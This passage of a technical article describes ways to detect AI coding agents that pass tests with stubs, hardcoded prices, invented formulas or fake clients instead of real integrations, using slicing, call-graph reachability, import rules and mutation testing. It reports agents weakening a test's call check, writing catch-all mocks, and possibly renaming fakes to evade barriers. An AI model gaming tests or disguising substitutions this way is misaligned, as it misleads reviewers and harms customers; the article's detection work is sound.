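The backward slices correctly contain both parameters, because the conditions decide which return statement runs. Sending 2 kg to postcode 10115 costs 7.90 and sending 3 kg there costs 9.90, so changing the weight alone changes the price. Because the answer table's output depends on its inputs, a check that looks only for functions that ignore their inputs will not flag it.

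*Sliced Slices* separates data influences from control influences, and that distinction is still useful here. Without the control links, the slice of each return statement contains only one literal. The inputs determine which of three fixed prices the function returns, but they aren't used to calculate any of them. A tool could report this and list the three prices for a reviewer to compare with the expected values in the tests.

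The original answer table used a dictionary, and `prices.get((weight_kg, postcode), 9.90)` behaves like the conditions above. But an ordinary dependence graph treats a call's arguments as data that may flow into its result, so both parameters appear in the data slice and the warning disappears. To give the same answer for both versions, the tool needs a special rule that treats the lookup key as merely selecting a value when the dictionary contains only literals.

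The warning alone isn't enough reason to block a merge, because many correct functions return only fixed values. A postcode validator returns only True or False, and a table of tax rates contains only fixed numbers. The warning is more useful when the task asks for a calculation or for data from outside the program.

### Asking whether the function can reach the carrier

Slicing doesn't expose the invented formula, `6.70 + 0.60 * weight_kg` plus an island fee, even though the function never contacts the carrier. The weight contributes to the price and the postcode determines the fee, so both inputs affect the output.

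A *reachability query* looks for this contact. It uses a *call graph*, which records which functions call which others. Su and McMillan (2025), in *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?*, describe call graphs as an aid for programmers who need to find their way around a large program. For a merge gate, the question is whether any chain of calls leads from `shipping_quote` to a function that contacts the carrier. Once the graph exists, the search is short:

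```python
def can_reach(start, targets, calls):
    seen, pending = {start}, [start]
    while pending:
        function = pending.pop()
        if function in targets:
            return True
        for callee in calls.get(function, ()):
            if callee not in seen:
                seen.add(callee)
                pending.append(callee)
    return False
```

Here `calls` is the call graph and `targets` is the set of functions that count as contacting the carrier. The invented formula calls only `round`, so the search returns False almost immediately.

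Somebody has to choose the targets based on the task, not the code. `CarrierClient.price` is the obvious target if the client already exists and works. If the agent wrote the client as part of the same change, `CarrierClient.price` might itself return a fixed number, so the target should be the library function that sends requests over the network. But a function that sends usage statistics to another server also reaches that library function. Ideally, the query would require a path that goes through the carrier's client to the network library.

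The table shows what each check should find in the five versions, assuming that the tool builds its graphs correctly:

| Version | Returns one literal | Unused parameter | Price ignores an input | Returns only fixed values | No path to the carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked stub | flags | flags | flags | flags | flags |
| Bare constant | flags | flags | flags | flags | flags |
| Answer table | misses | misses | misses | flags, if it uses conditions or the tool has a rule for lookups | flags |
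| Invented formula | misses | misses | misses | misses | flags |
| Silent fallback | misses | misses | misses | misses | misses |

The silent fallback passes every check because it does call the carrier. The reachability query tests only whether a path exists, and one does through `try`, regardless of how often the program takes the other path.

Reachability alone is also easy to satisfy with a call that has no purpose:

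```python
def shipping_quote(weight_kg, postcode):
    CarrierClient().price(weight_kg, postcode)
    return round(6.70 + 0.60 * weight_kg, 2)
```

This version contacts the carrier, discards the reply and returns an invented price. Slicing and reachability analysis together detect this, because the carrier's reply isn't in the slice of the returned price. A stricter rule would require the reply to contribute to the price.

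A team could also apply this rule to each return statement separately. In the silent fallback, the second return statement uses data from `FakeCarrierClient` and none from the real carrier's reply. The tool would have to ignore control dependence, because the fallback runs only when the real call fails, and following that link would put the real call back in the slice. This stricter rule would catch the silent fallback, but it would also flag a cache that returns yesterday's price or a default rate that the shop asked for. The extra flags seem acceptable for an integration as important as pricing, where a reviewer ought to look at every alternative source anyway.

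A conventional tool gives the same answer every time it traces calls, which is an advantage over a language model in a check that can block a merge. Su and McMillan also found that GPT-4o, Gemini and two smaller models were poor at producing syntax trees, call graphs and data-flow graphs, even though they were good at writing code. Those models are old now, so current ones may do better.

### Why no tool can always get this right

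No program can decide for every function whether it ignores an input. Horváth and colleagues give a short proof for a closely related question, whether a variable always keeps the same value. In their example, `x` starts as 5 and becomes 6 only if some other program eventually finishes. An analyser that could always determine whether `x` stays constant could also determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved no program can do. The same argument covers ignored inputs if `x` becomes the parcel's weight instead of 6 and the function returns `x`.

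The proof rules out a perfect checker for all programs, but it says little about short functions in an online shop. Horváth and colleagues add that approximations work well most of the time, partly because programmers avoid code with dependencies too complicated for people to follow. The more common problem for a gate is that dependence graphs record how code is written, and this can differ from what it computes. Consider a stub with this return statement:

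```python
return weight_kg * 0 + 9.99
```

A program slice for a parcel's price can include its weight even when every parcel costs 9.99. Mastroeni and Zanardini give a similar example in *Abstract Program Slicing* (2016), where a program sets `d` to `2*c + b + a - a`. An ordinary slice includes `a`, `b` and `c`, but the two uses of `a` cancel out, so the value of `d` depends only on `b` and `c`. Whether `d` is even or odd depends only on `b`, because `2*c` is always even.

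Mastroeni and Zanardini show how to remove dependencies like the one on `a` from the graph before slicing. For properties such as evenness, removing links doesn't work, so they use a separate system of logical rules. A simpler tool could first apply a few rules of arithmetic, such as replacing anything times zero with zero. That rule isn't quite safe, because infinity times zero is "not a number" in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Under the strict definition, the stub doesn't ignore its input, since an infinitely heavy parcel would get a different answer. A gate could reasonably limit the definition to weights that a carrier would accept.

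Switches in the code cause a more realistic version of the same problem:

```python
USE_LIVE_PRICES = False

def shipping_quote(weight_kg, postcode):
    if USE_LIVE_PRICES:
        return CarrierClient().price(weight_kg, postcode)
    return 7.90
```

The dependence graph includes both branches, so the inputs appear in the slice and the reachability query finds the carrier, even though the function never calls it in practice. A *path-sensitive* analysis, which considers each route through the program separately, could track the switch's value and discard the first branch. Horváth and colleagues warn that its running time can grow exponentially with the number of branches, although existing tools manage it on large projects.

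Becker-Kupczok and colleagues limit the computation by tracking only constants at first. They add other values when an undecided branch would create too many new states to explore, or when the analysis finds a suspicious flow that might not be real. Tracking a constant switch like the one above takes little computation this way. But if the shop reads the switch from a settings file on the production server, path-sensitive analysis can't determine from the code alone which branch runs.

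### Calls that the code does not name

Call graphs are least reliable when the code doesn't say which function it will call. Many projects pass the client in from outside, a practice known as *dependency injection*:

```python
class Shop:
    def __init__(self, client):
        self.client = client

    def shipping_quote(self, weight_kg, postcode):
        return self.client.price(weight_kg, postcode)
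```

This is good design because a test can use a fake client without changing the shop. But the code of `shipping_quote` is also the same whether the production program creates `Shop(CarrierClient())` or `Shop(FakeCarrierClient())`. The `price` method is selected when the program runs, which is called *dynamic dispatch*. Horváth and colleagues explain that an analyser can't determine which method will run unless it can find where the program created the object.

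If an analyser can't find where the client is created and links the call to every method named `price`, the query finds a path to the carrier even when production uses the fake, so it misses the substitution. If the analyser adds no link, the query reports correct code as a substitution. Starting the search where the production program assembles its parts often avoids both errors, because the constructor call there names the client. Type annotations also help, although a parameter annotated as `CarrierClient` can still receive a fake that inherits from it.

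A program that uses *reflection* looks up a class or function by name while it is running, for example by reading the text "CarrierClient" from a settings file. The call graph is then missing the link to that class or function. The gate should report the result as unknown in that case, since "no path found" would suggest that the tool had checked every possibility.

### The missing recall figures

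The documentation for these rules gives no recall figures for AI-written stubs. The PyPI page for AI-SLOP Detector lists many patterns but doesn't give the share of real stubs they detect. *Décalage* reports figures for its body classes, but only for very small models.

In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) tested a setup somewhat closer to a merge gate. They ran Pylint and the security linter Bandit on GPT-4o's answers to 470 Python problems and sent the warnings back to the model for up to ten rounds. The share of answers with reliability warnings fell from over 50% to 11%. Pylint's unused-argument check is only one of the 155 checks behind that figure, so the fall doesn't show how many stubs the linter found or missed.

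The experiment also shows why fewer warnings need not mean fewer substitutions. Blyth and colleagues scored each answer by its remaining warnings and gave any answer that failed the tests the worst possible score. A tidily formatted answer table that passes the tests would score very well. A model could also improve its score by prefixing an ignored parameter with an underscore.

A team could measure each rule's recall on its own project by replacing the bodies of some working functions with the five kinds of substitution and counting how many the rule flags. Recall on real substitutions could be lower, because planted stubs are probably simpler than the ones agents leave.

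## Keeping mocks and fake clients out of production code

The silent fallback is the only one of the five versions of `shipping_quote` that contains a test double. Its `FakeCarrierClient` is useful in tests and can harm a customer only if the production program can load it. A team can therefore forbid production code from using anything written for testing, without having to check what a function computes. Several build tools and linters enforce such a ban reliably, provided someone has put the fake where the ban applies.

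### How a fake reaches production

Suppose the shop's production code is in a folder called `shop`, and `FakeCarrierClient` is in `tests/fakes.py`. The simplest way for the fake to get into production is a direct import, where a file in `shop` contains `from tests.fakes import FakeCarrierClient` and `shipping_quote` gets every price from the fake. An agent without a password for the carrier's service might write this just to get the function running.

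The fake can also be the default argument of a constructor:

```python
class Shop:
    def __init__(self, client=None):
        self.client = client or FakeCarrierClient()
```

The tests pass whether or not they supply a client, but the production program has to supply the real one. If it creates a `Shop()` without a client anywhere, customers get recorded prices.

An environment flag, a setting that the program reads from the machine it runs on, can select the fake too:

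```python
if os.environ.get("CARRIER_MODE") == "live":
    client = CarrierClient()
else:
    client = FakeCarrierClient()
```

Developers like this arrangement because they can work without a network connection. But the `else` branch selects the fake client, so a production server uses it if nobody has set `CARRIER_MODE` or if somebody has typed "Live" with a capital. If the condition is reversed so that only the exact value "fake" selects the fake client, a production server with either mistake still uses the real one.

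The last way fake code can reach production is through an error handler. In the silent fallback, the handler uses the fake client only when the call to the carrier fails. A handler can also return hardcoded data, such as `return 9.90`, without using a fake class.

The fake responds at different times in these four cases, but the production file always has to get the fake's class from somewhere, and most barriers target that step.

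### Separate source trees and test-only targets

Gradle, a build tool for Java and related languages, keeps tests separate from production code by default. Its Java plugin gives every project a dedicated `test` source set, according to Gradle's *Testing in Java & JVM projects*. Tests can use production classes, but the compiler can't access test classes when it builds production code, so the build fails if production code directly imports a fake from the test source set.

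Teams often want to share one fake between several projects. Gradle's *Class JavaTestFixturesPlugin* describes a third source set for this, called `testFixtures`. A project's own tests can use it automatically, while other projects have to declare a dependency on it. Fakt's *Test fixtures*, from the documentation of a tool that generates fakes in Kotlin, shows such a declaration:

`testImplementation(testFixtures(projects.core))`

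The word `testImplementation` makes the fakes available only to the tests. If an agent changes it to `implementation`, production code can use them too, and the diff shows only one shortened word in a build file. A person should review any such change.

According to Gradle's *JVM Test Suite Plugin*, each group of tests can also have its own dependencies. A team could make a mocking library available to the unit tests but not to the integration tests, which are supposed to use real components.

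Python has no comparable separation. It looks for modules while the program runs, so `from tests.fakes import FakeCarrierClient` works wherever the `tests` folder is next to `shop`, which includes most developers' machines. A team can get some of this protection by having continuous integration build the package without its tests, install it on a clean machine and import every module. This check catches imports of test code at the top of a file, but it misses an import inside an `except` block that doesn't run until the carrier fails.

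Bazel, a build tool for large projects in many languages, has an explicit rule for keeping test-only code out of production. Developers divide the project into targets, such as libraries, programs and tests, and list what each target depends on. If they mark a target `testonly`, Bazel won't build any production target that depends on it. Aspect Build's *Preventing production code depending on experiments* uses the mark to stop production services from depending on low-quality experimental code, directly or through other libraries. The rule catches indirect dependencies because every library that uses a `testonly` target must also carry the mark.

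Aspect Build applies the `testonly` mark to a whole folder by default, which would also work for a folder of fakes. VirtusLab's *1.2.4 testonly Attribute* warns that a single target can still opt out by setting `testonly = False`, and recommends a small query to guard folders that must stay test-only. Someone also has to add the mark in the first place. OpenDev's *bazel* records a commit in which a developer added it to several existing libraries of the code-review system Gerrit. Until then, Bazel wasn't set to stop production code from using them.

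The mark applies to whole targets, not individual classes, so if one library contains both `CarrierClient` and `FakeCarrierClient`, a developer has to split it before Bazel can block the fake.

### An import rule for the shop

Projects that don't use such a build tool can check imports with a linter. Import Linter does this for Python. A team writes *contracts* that specify which modules may import which, and the tool compares them with the import statements in the code. For the shop, the contract could look like this:

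```ini
[importlinter]
root_package = shop
include_external_packages = True

[importlinter:contract:no-test-code]
name = Production code must not import test code
type = forbidden
source_modules =
    shop
forbidden_modules =
    tests
    unittest
    pytest
```

The second line of settings is needed because the three forbidden packages are outside `shop`. According to Import Linter's *Contract types*, the tool accepts only the top-level name of an outside package. A team therefore can't forbid `unittest.mock`, Python's built-in mocking library, without forbidding all of `unittest`. This is a minor limitation, since a web shop has little reason to load a testing framework.

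Some teams keep their fakes inside the production package, for example in `shop/testing`. A contract that names `shop` as the source and `shop.testing` as forbidden would never flag anything, because Import Linter always lets a package import its own submodules. The team can instead list the source modules one by one, such as `shop.quotes` and `shop.checkout`. Import Linter's *Contract types* also describes a *protected* contract, which would let only the modules on an allow-list import `shop.testing` directly.

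Contracts also have an `ignore_imports` setting for exceptions. An agent that breaks the rule can remove the warning by adding `shop.quotes -> tests` there, so a new exception needs the same attention as a new suppression comment. Like the call graphs described earlier, an import checker can't detect an import when the program reads the module's name from a settings file.

Other languages have similar tools. In JavaScript and TypeScript projects, dependency-cruiser can forbid production files from importing test files or development-only packages. ArchUnit lets Java teams write such rules as ordinary unit tests. Its rules can also match class names, for example to forbid production code from using any class whose name starts with "Fake", wherever that class is.

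### Naming rules and start-up checks

A naming rule works even when test code and production code share a folder. The team ends every test-only function name in `_for_testing` and starts every fake class name with `Fake`, and a linter flags any use of those names in production files. The rule needs some exceptions. For example, a ban on the word "stub" would flag working integrations that use gRPC, a common system for calling remote services, because the real client in gRPC is called a stub.

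A start-up check examines the objects that the program has actually created, not its source code:

```python
if os.environ.get("APP_ENV", "production") == "production":
    if type(shop.client) is not CarrierClient:
        raise RuntimeError("production needs the real carrier client")
```

The program defaults to production when `APP_ENV` is unset, because wrongly treating an environment as production is safer than the reverse. The check compares the exact type because a fake that inherits from `CarrierClient` would pass a check that accepted subclasses. It can catch a fake before merge only if continuous integration starts the program with the production settings. Even then, it shows only that the shop holds the right client. A later section covers tests of whether that client contacts the real service.

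The start-up check misses the silent fallback because the fallback hasn't created the fake client yet. A guard inside the fake is more useful here. If the constructor of `FakeCarrierClient` raises an error whenever `APP_ENV` isn't "test", the fallback fails too, and the customer sees an error instead of a made-up price.

| Barrier | Direct import | Default argument | Environment flag | Error handler |
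|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradle source sets, Bazel's `testonly`, import rules | closes | closes for fakes in test code | closes for fakes in test code | closes for fakes in test code |
| Naming rule | closes if the name follows the rule | closes if the name follows the rule | closes if the name follows the rule | closes if the name follows the rule |
| Start-up check | misses | closes | closes | misses |
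| Guard inside the fake | closes | closes | closes | turns the fake price into an error |

None of these barriers catches a handler that returns 9.90 directly. That is a matter for the static checks of each return statement.

### A fake with an ordinary name

Suppose the agent writes this class in `shop/rates.py`:

```python
class RegionalRates:
    def price(self, weight_kg, postcode):
        return 13.90 if postcode.startswith("8") else 7.90
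```

`RegionalRates` offers the same method as the carrier's client and returns the expected price in both tests, so it can replace `FakeCarrierClient` in any of the examples above. When `shop/quotes.py` imports it, one production module is importing another. No Import Linter contract forbids that, Bazel finds no `testonly` mark, and the name contains no suspicious word. All these rules depend on a class's location or name, both of which the agent chose.

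Like the comment search, the barriers may encourage agents to evade them, because copying the fake into `shop` under a new name takes less work than connecting the real client and needs no password. How often agents do this is unknown.

The start-up check does better because `RegionalRates` is not `CarrierClient`, but it works only if the shop holds the class as its client. A team could also flag every new production class that has the same methods as an existing client. There should be few, so a reviewer can check where each one gets the values it returns. Some will be legitimate, such as a fake used in a demo mode.

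### How often agents add mocks to tests

Coding agents write a lot of test doubles. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined 1,254,878 commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories that contained files associated with a coding agent. They attributed a commit to an agent if it named one as author or co-author. They counted a mock when a test file gained a new identifier containing a word such as "mock", "fake", "stub", "spy" or "dummy", so their "mocks" include all kinds of test doubles.

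| | Agent commits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 48,563 | 1,206,315 |
| Changed test files | 11,035 (23%) | 158,326 (13%) |
| Added mocks to tests | 3,934 | 40,966 |
| Share of test-changing commits that added mocks | 36% | 26% |

The 36% and 26% are shares of the commits that changed tests, although the paper's abstract presents them as shares of all commits. About 8% of all agent commits and 3% of all other commits added mocks.

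Part of the gap comes from differences between projects. Hora and Robbes compared agents with other authors inside the same repository. In the 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the median share was 36% for agents and 28% for other authors, a small effect size. In the 282 repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the medians were 27% and 24%, a negligible effect size. Agents seem to mock somewhat more than people do.

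The labels are fairly reliable where the researchers checked them. All 500 agent commits they inspected came from agents, and 94 of 100 mock commits contained mocks. But developers can use an agent without naming it in the commit, so the "other" group probably contains some agent work, which would make the difference look smaller than it is.

Instructions may also affect how often agents use mocks. The browser-use project tells agents "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects!!", with an exception for language models. Hora and Robbes found only five agent commits with mocks in that project, two of which seemed to break the rule. In Home Assistant, whose instructions recommend mocking external services, 61 of the 87 agent commits that changed tests had mocks. A comparison of two projects can't show that the instructions caused the difference.

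The study covers only test files and doesn't show how many of these mocks were unnecessary or how many fakes ended up in production code. It does suggest that a team using agents will accumulate more test doubles that production code could import by mistake.

### Mocks that give every input the same answer

A mock can also be a poor imitation of the component it replaces. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well six language models and three coding agents write mocks. It took 165 Java and Python test suites with carefully checked mocks, removed the mock objects, their prepared replies and the checks on how the program had called them, and had the models and agents fill the gaps. The paper calls the prepared replies *stubs*, a common usage in testing that differs from the stub functions discussed so far.

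Agents were good at getting the tests to pass. On Java, the model DeepSeek-v4-pro passed 44.1% of the tests when it had one attempt and no feedback, while agents using the same model passed 71% to 89%. But the passing tests often differed from the originals:

| Agents' match with the original (F1) | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Mock objects | 84% | 82% |
| Prepared replies | 69% | 49% |
| Checks on calls | 62% | 45% |

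Raising the time limit from five to ten minutes produced more tests that ran, but didn't improve the match scores. These scores measure agreement with one reference solution, and a different reply can sometimes serve just as well, so 49% doesn't mean that half of the replies were wrong. All three agents used the same model, and a stronger one might do better.

An agent can get a test to pass by weakening it, as Claude Code did with a test from the monitoring system Zipkin. The original test required exactly two calls to a function that looks up a database version. Claude Code first checked for one call, and the test failed. It then changed the check to "at least once", and the test passed but could no longer detect an unnecessary third call.

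The *catch-all stub* is closest to hardcoded production code. A test for Apollo, which distributes settings to other programs, needed a mock to indicate whether a trial release applied to a given client. The original mock returned `false` by default and `true` only for one combination of application, address and settings group. The agent's version always returned `true`. The test still passed, but it would also have passed if the program had sent the wrong address.

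For the shop, a catch-all stub would be a single line:

```python
client.price.return_value = 7.90
```

A test with this mock would still pass if `shipping_quote` sent the weight in grams or swapped its two inputs, because the mock returns 7.90 for every request. If an agent moved the same behaviour into a production class with an ordinary name, `shipping_quote` would again return a hardcoded constant, but the constant would be one call further away. The function would still pass both inputs to a client and return the client's reply, so a reviewer who read only that function would find nothing wrong.

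## Legitimate constants, intentional stubs and false alarms

A function that ignores its inputs and returns 7.90 is correct if the shop charges a flat rate. Healthy projects contain many functions that intentionally do nothing, return a constant or use fake data. The checks described so far flag a lot of them.

### Code that only looks substituted

Suppose the shop adds a second carrier, and the diff contains these classes:

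```python
class Carrier(Protocol):
    def price(self, weight_kg, postcode) -> float: ...

class LetterPost(Carrier):
    def price(self, weight_kg, postcode):
        return LetterPostClient().price(weight_kg, postcode)

    def supports_refunds(self):
        return False

class NoDiscount:
    def amount(self, order):
        return 0.0
```

A simple tool could mistake three of these four functions for stubs, but all four are correct. `Carrier` is a *protocol*, a description of the methods every carrier class must have, so its `price` method needs no body. This carrier gives no refunds, so `supports_refunds` returns false and the checkout hides the refund button. `NoDiscount` is a *null object*, a class that does nothing on purpose. It lets the checkout run the same code for customers with and without a discount.

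The function alone rarely settles the question, so a reviewer has to look elsewhere:

| Code | Why a check flags it | Context that clears it |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract or protocol method | empty body | the class is marked as abstract or as a protocol, and another class implements the method |
| Type stub file (`.pyi`) | every body is `...` | the file only describes types, and a matching module contains the code |
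| Null object | constant result, unused inputs | a sibling class does the real work |
| Default hook | empty body | a framework calls the method, and subclasses override it where they need to |
| Feature flag switched off | the real branch never runs | an issue gives the launch date, and tests cover both settings |
| Configuration constant | constant result | the request or a contract gives the number |
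| Capability method | always true or always false | the carrier's documentation confirms the answer |
| Demo mode | production code uses fake data | the request asks for it, and only an explicit setting starts it |
| Agreed stub | empty or constant body | the request allows it, and a linked issue describes the remaining work |

Tools can recognise the cases in the first two rows automatically. *NoEllipsis* skips abstract methods, protocols, `.pyi` files and empty constructors. According to PyPI, AI-SLOP Detector also skips its pattern checks for protocols and abstract classes, but it seems to classify whole files, so an ordinary stub in the same file as a protocol might go undetected.

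Empty hooks are harder to classify. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows a web server class that overrides the method `log_message` with an empty body. A docstring explains that the server should not log every request. The inherited method would do so, so the empty body is the requested behaviour.

Context that existed before the change is much better evidence than context the agent added with it. An agent that failed to get refunds working could write a `supports_refunds` method that returns false, identical to the one above. If the task required refunds from both carriers, that method is a substitution. A comment the agent added, such as "flat rate by design", or an issue it opened itself is equally weak evidence.

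### Why a rare problem produces mostly false alarms

Suppose, for illustration, that a team checks 1,000 changed functions, of which 20 (2%) are substitutions. A check with 80% recall and a 5% *false-positive rate* (the share of legitimate functions it wrongly flags) would flag 16 of the 20 substitutions and 49 of the 980 legitimate functions. Its precision would be 16/65, or about 25%.

In general, if *p* is the share of functions that are substitutions, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-positive rate,

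precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Changing one number at a time gives these results:

| Scenario | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original check | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| False-positive rate halved to 2.5% | 16 | 24.5 | 40% |
| Recall raised to 100% | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| Only 0.5% of functions are substitutions | 4 | 49.75 | 7% |

Halving the false-positive rate improves precision far more than catching every substitution would. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the check must wrongly flag no more than about one in 550 legitimate functions.

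Published "false-positive rates" often refer instead to the share of a tool's flags that are wrong. For the original check, that share is 75%, not 5%. Tools vary widely on this measure. *Actionable Warning Is Not Enough* (2025) collected 1,889 warnings that developers acted on and 39,052 false alarms from popular C projects, so fewer than 5% of the warnings led to action. Sonar, which makes SonarQube, reports that 3.2% of the 137 million issues its users reviewed in 2025 were false positives.

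Much of that gap may come from how people count. Sonar's figure covers only issues on which users gave feedback. Other researchers count every warning that nobody fixed, and *A Large-Scale Collection Of (Non-)Actionable Static Code Analysis Reports* (2025) acknowledges that developers may never have seen some of those warnings. None of these figures is specific to substituted code.

### How people and agents respond to noise

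The best-known evidence on noisy warnings is old and concerns code written by people. In May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers spent a week on warnings from FindBugs, a Java analyser. They fixed 640 of the 3,954 warnings they reviewed (16%), according to the 2018 article *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*. Many of the others pointed to real bugs that weren't important enough to fix.

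Google counts a warning as an *effective false positive* if a developer sees it and does nothing useful about it, even if the warning is correct. One check on formatted text drew weekly complaints that it was wrong, although it was right every time. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the message. In a merge gate, the message "the returned price doesn't depend on the weight" would probably get a better response than "unused argument".

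Developers are also more likely to fix issues reported during code review. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, from 2019, describes how the company first ran its analyser Infer every night and assigned 20 to 30 of the issues to developers. They fixed almost none, although the Infer team thought fewer than 20% of the reports were false. When the same analysis posted its findings during code review, developers fixed over 70%. Pre-merge checks have the same advantage because the author is still working on the change.

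Over two-thirds of the papers reviewed in *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026) mention false alarms as a problem for developers. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 433 alarms from Tencent and found that 328 (76%) were false. Developers there spend 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm. Those alarms concerned crashes such as division by zero, and a reviewer who knows what was requested can probably judge a suspected stub faster.

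An agent is less likely to ignore a false alarm, and acting on one can be worse than ignoring it. In an example from *CodeCureAgent* (2025), SonarQube flagged a field as unused and its documentation recommended deleting the field, which would have broken the program. Sonar also warns that an agent forced to "fix" a problem that doesn't exist may introduce a real bug. If a gate flags `supports_refunds` because it always returns false, the agent might invent a condition under which it returns true. CodeCureAgent avoids some of these mistakes by classifying each warning as true or false before it changes any code.

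### Remedies and their costs

**Checking only new code** removes the backlog of old warnings. PVS-Studio's *Baselining analysis results (suppressing warnings for existing code)* (2026) describes this for teams that introduce an analyser into an existing project. However, an old stub can become dangerous without changing. Suppose the shop merged a fixed-price stub in March for a page that customers couldn't open, and an agent links that page to the checkout in June. The June diff contains the link but not the stub. A gate could also check every function that the new code calls, but this would produce more warnings.

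**Allowlists** name functions or folders that a check should skip. An entry for `NoDiscount.amount` does little harm, but an entry for a whole folder also covers every stub that an agent later puts there. According to the PyPI page for AI-SLOP Detector, the tool's settings file shows outsiders a project's weak spots because it lists functions too complex to refactor. The tool keeps this file out of the shared repository by default, so reviewers don't see new exemptions in the diff. A team using the tool as a merge gate should probably share the file internally.

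**Waivers** exempt a single finding and give a reason. A useful one also has an owner and an expiry date:

```python
def express_quote(weight_kg, postcode):
    # stub-ok: issue 812, owner Lena, expires 2027-01-31
    raise NotImplementedError("express delivery starts in February")
```

After the expiry date, the gate flags the function again. Ordinary suppression comments don't expire, and Hu and colleagues found that they pile up. The 46 Python projects in the study contained 7,357 of them. In the ten projects examined closely, 50.8% of the comments no longer suppressed any warning.

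Old suppressions can also hide new problems. Hu and colleagues found 59 suppressions that came to hide more warnings than they did at first. One initially hid three warnings and later hid 56 more. In 36 of the 59 cases, one person edited the file when the suppression first appeared and another when the extra warnings did, so the second person may not have known about the suppression.

A suppression is weak evidence that the alarm was false. Hu and colleagues sorted 446 suppressed warnings by reason, some under more than one. False positives made up 34.4% of the resulting 459 entries, and unfinished work made up 3.3%. *Quieting the Static* (2023), a study of 1,425 Java projects, found that false positives caused only a minor share of suppressions and that many suppressions added technical debt. Python developers often suppress unused-argument warnings, which catch the bare constant, and warnings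 about overly broad exception handling, which would point to the silent fallback.

Microsoft (2025) has added better tracking and justification for suppressions to its C++ analyser, so that teams can audit them. Expiry dates take more work because somebody has to renew or remove each waiver, and one that expires overnight can block a colleague's unrelated change. A daily job that reminds the owner a week before a waiver expires would avoid most of these surprises.

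**Requiring intentional stubs to raise an error** makes forgotten ones easy to notice. The rule can't apply to null objects or default hooks, which have to run without raising an error. It also hinders a designer who needs sample prices to build a page, although a demo mode can supply those. NoEllipsis reports functions that only raise `NotImplementedError` as warnings, so they don't fail a build set to stop only on errors. It does the same for functions that contain only `pass`, but those fail silently, so a team may want a stricter setting for them.

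**Warning instead of blocking** does less harm when the check is wrong, but people can ignore warnings. Google found that its developers ignored compiler warnings, so it made those checks either break the build or appear as comments in code review. A check that breaks the build must have no effective false positives, while one that comments in code review may have up to 10%. Reviewers can click "Not useful" on a finding, and the team disables noisy analysers until their authors improve them. In a later book chapter, Google reports an overall effective false-positive rate just below 5%.

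By these standards, the illustrative check with 25% precision is too noisy even for code review. A team could still block a merge on something unambiguous, such as the phrase "DO NOT SUBMIT" in a commit message, as Google's gate can. It could first test less certain checks on past changes. Facebook's *Zoncolan* (2019) describes a similar procedure for security rules, in which an engineer reviews a new rule's first results and the rule runs on every change only once it is precise enough.

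Judging a rule after that trial is difficult because nobody knows how many problems the code contains. *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*, a paper from Amazon, notes that companies therefore often use the *fix rate*, the share of warnings that lead to a code change in the same review. This number can mislead with coding agents, because deleting a TODO comment would count as a fix. AI-SLOP Detector has the opposite problem because it treats ignored flags as possible false positives when it adjusts its scoring to the project. If everyone overlooks a real stub, the tool could become more lenient.

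### When to accept more false alarms

NoEllipsis's preference for misses over false alarms makes sense for a general tool, since users who get ten useless warnings on the first day will probably uninstall it. The opposite policy makes sense for a function like this one:

```python
def signature_is_valid(message, signature):
    return True
```

If the shop uses it to verify payment notices, anyone can forge a notice and get goods for free. The article on Facebook's analysers says the company tolerates more false positives when a missed bug could affect security or privacy. Tencent goes further, according to Du and colleagues, by having developers review every alarm and a second reviewer check their verdicts.

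Even 25% precision can be acceptable here. At 15 minutes per flag, the middle of Tencent's range, reviewing the 65 flags in the example would take about 16 hours and reveal 16 substitutions, or roughly one per hour. An hour of review is worthwhile if it prevents months of forged payments, but possibly not if it only catches a misplaced label in an internal report. Sensitive code is also usually a small part of a project. If 50 of the 1,000 functions handled payments or logins, a stricter check that wrongly flagged 20% of those would add only about ten false alarms.

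A language model might filter some of these out. In the Tencent experiment, a method that combined a model with static analysis removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and kept most of the real bugs. The model-based methods that Du and colleagues tested cost at most 12 cents per alarm on average. But those alarms could usually be checked from the code alone, for example by working out whether a divisor can ever be zero. Whether `return 7.90` is a flat rate depends on what the shop asked for, so a filter for substitutions would also need the request and might do much worse. For payment code, it seems safer to use such a filter only to decide which flags a person reads first.

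## Mutation testing and whether the tests would notice a stub

Whether `return 7.90` is correct depends on what the user asked for, and the tests are supposed to check that. But some tests pass whatever a function returns, and passing them is no evidence that the agent wrote the real code.

*Mutation testing* measures how well a test suite detects faults. A tool puts deliberate faults into the program, reruns the tests and records which faults make a test fail. This can show that a stub would have passed the tests, but not whether the agent delivered one.

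### Killed, surviving and equivalent mutants

Each faulty copy of the program is a *mutant*. A typical tool creates one by changing a single operator or number, such as `+` to `-` or 7.90 to 8.90. If at least one test fails on the mutant, the tests have *killed* it. If every test passes, the mutant *survives*, and the team has found a specific fault that its tests miss. All the tests must pass on the original program first, because otherwise a failure on a mutant might not be caused by the change.

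Some mutants survive because they aren't faulty at all. Suppose the shop asks two carriers for a price and takes the cheaper one:

```python
def cheaper(a, b):
    return a if a < b else b
```

Replacing `<` with `<=` changes the choice only when both prices are equal, and then it doesn't matter which one the function returns. No test can kill such an *equivalent mutant*, so the *mutation score* leaves it out:

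mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

If a tool creates 20 mutants, two of them equivalent, and the tests kill 12, then six real faults survive and the score is 12/18, or 67%. Finding the equivalent mutants requires inspecting the survivors by hand, so many tools divide by all 20 and report 60%.

### Removing the whole body

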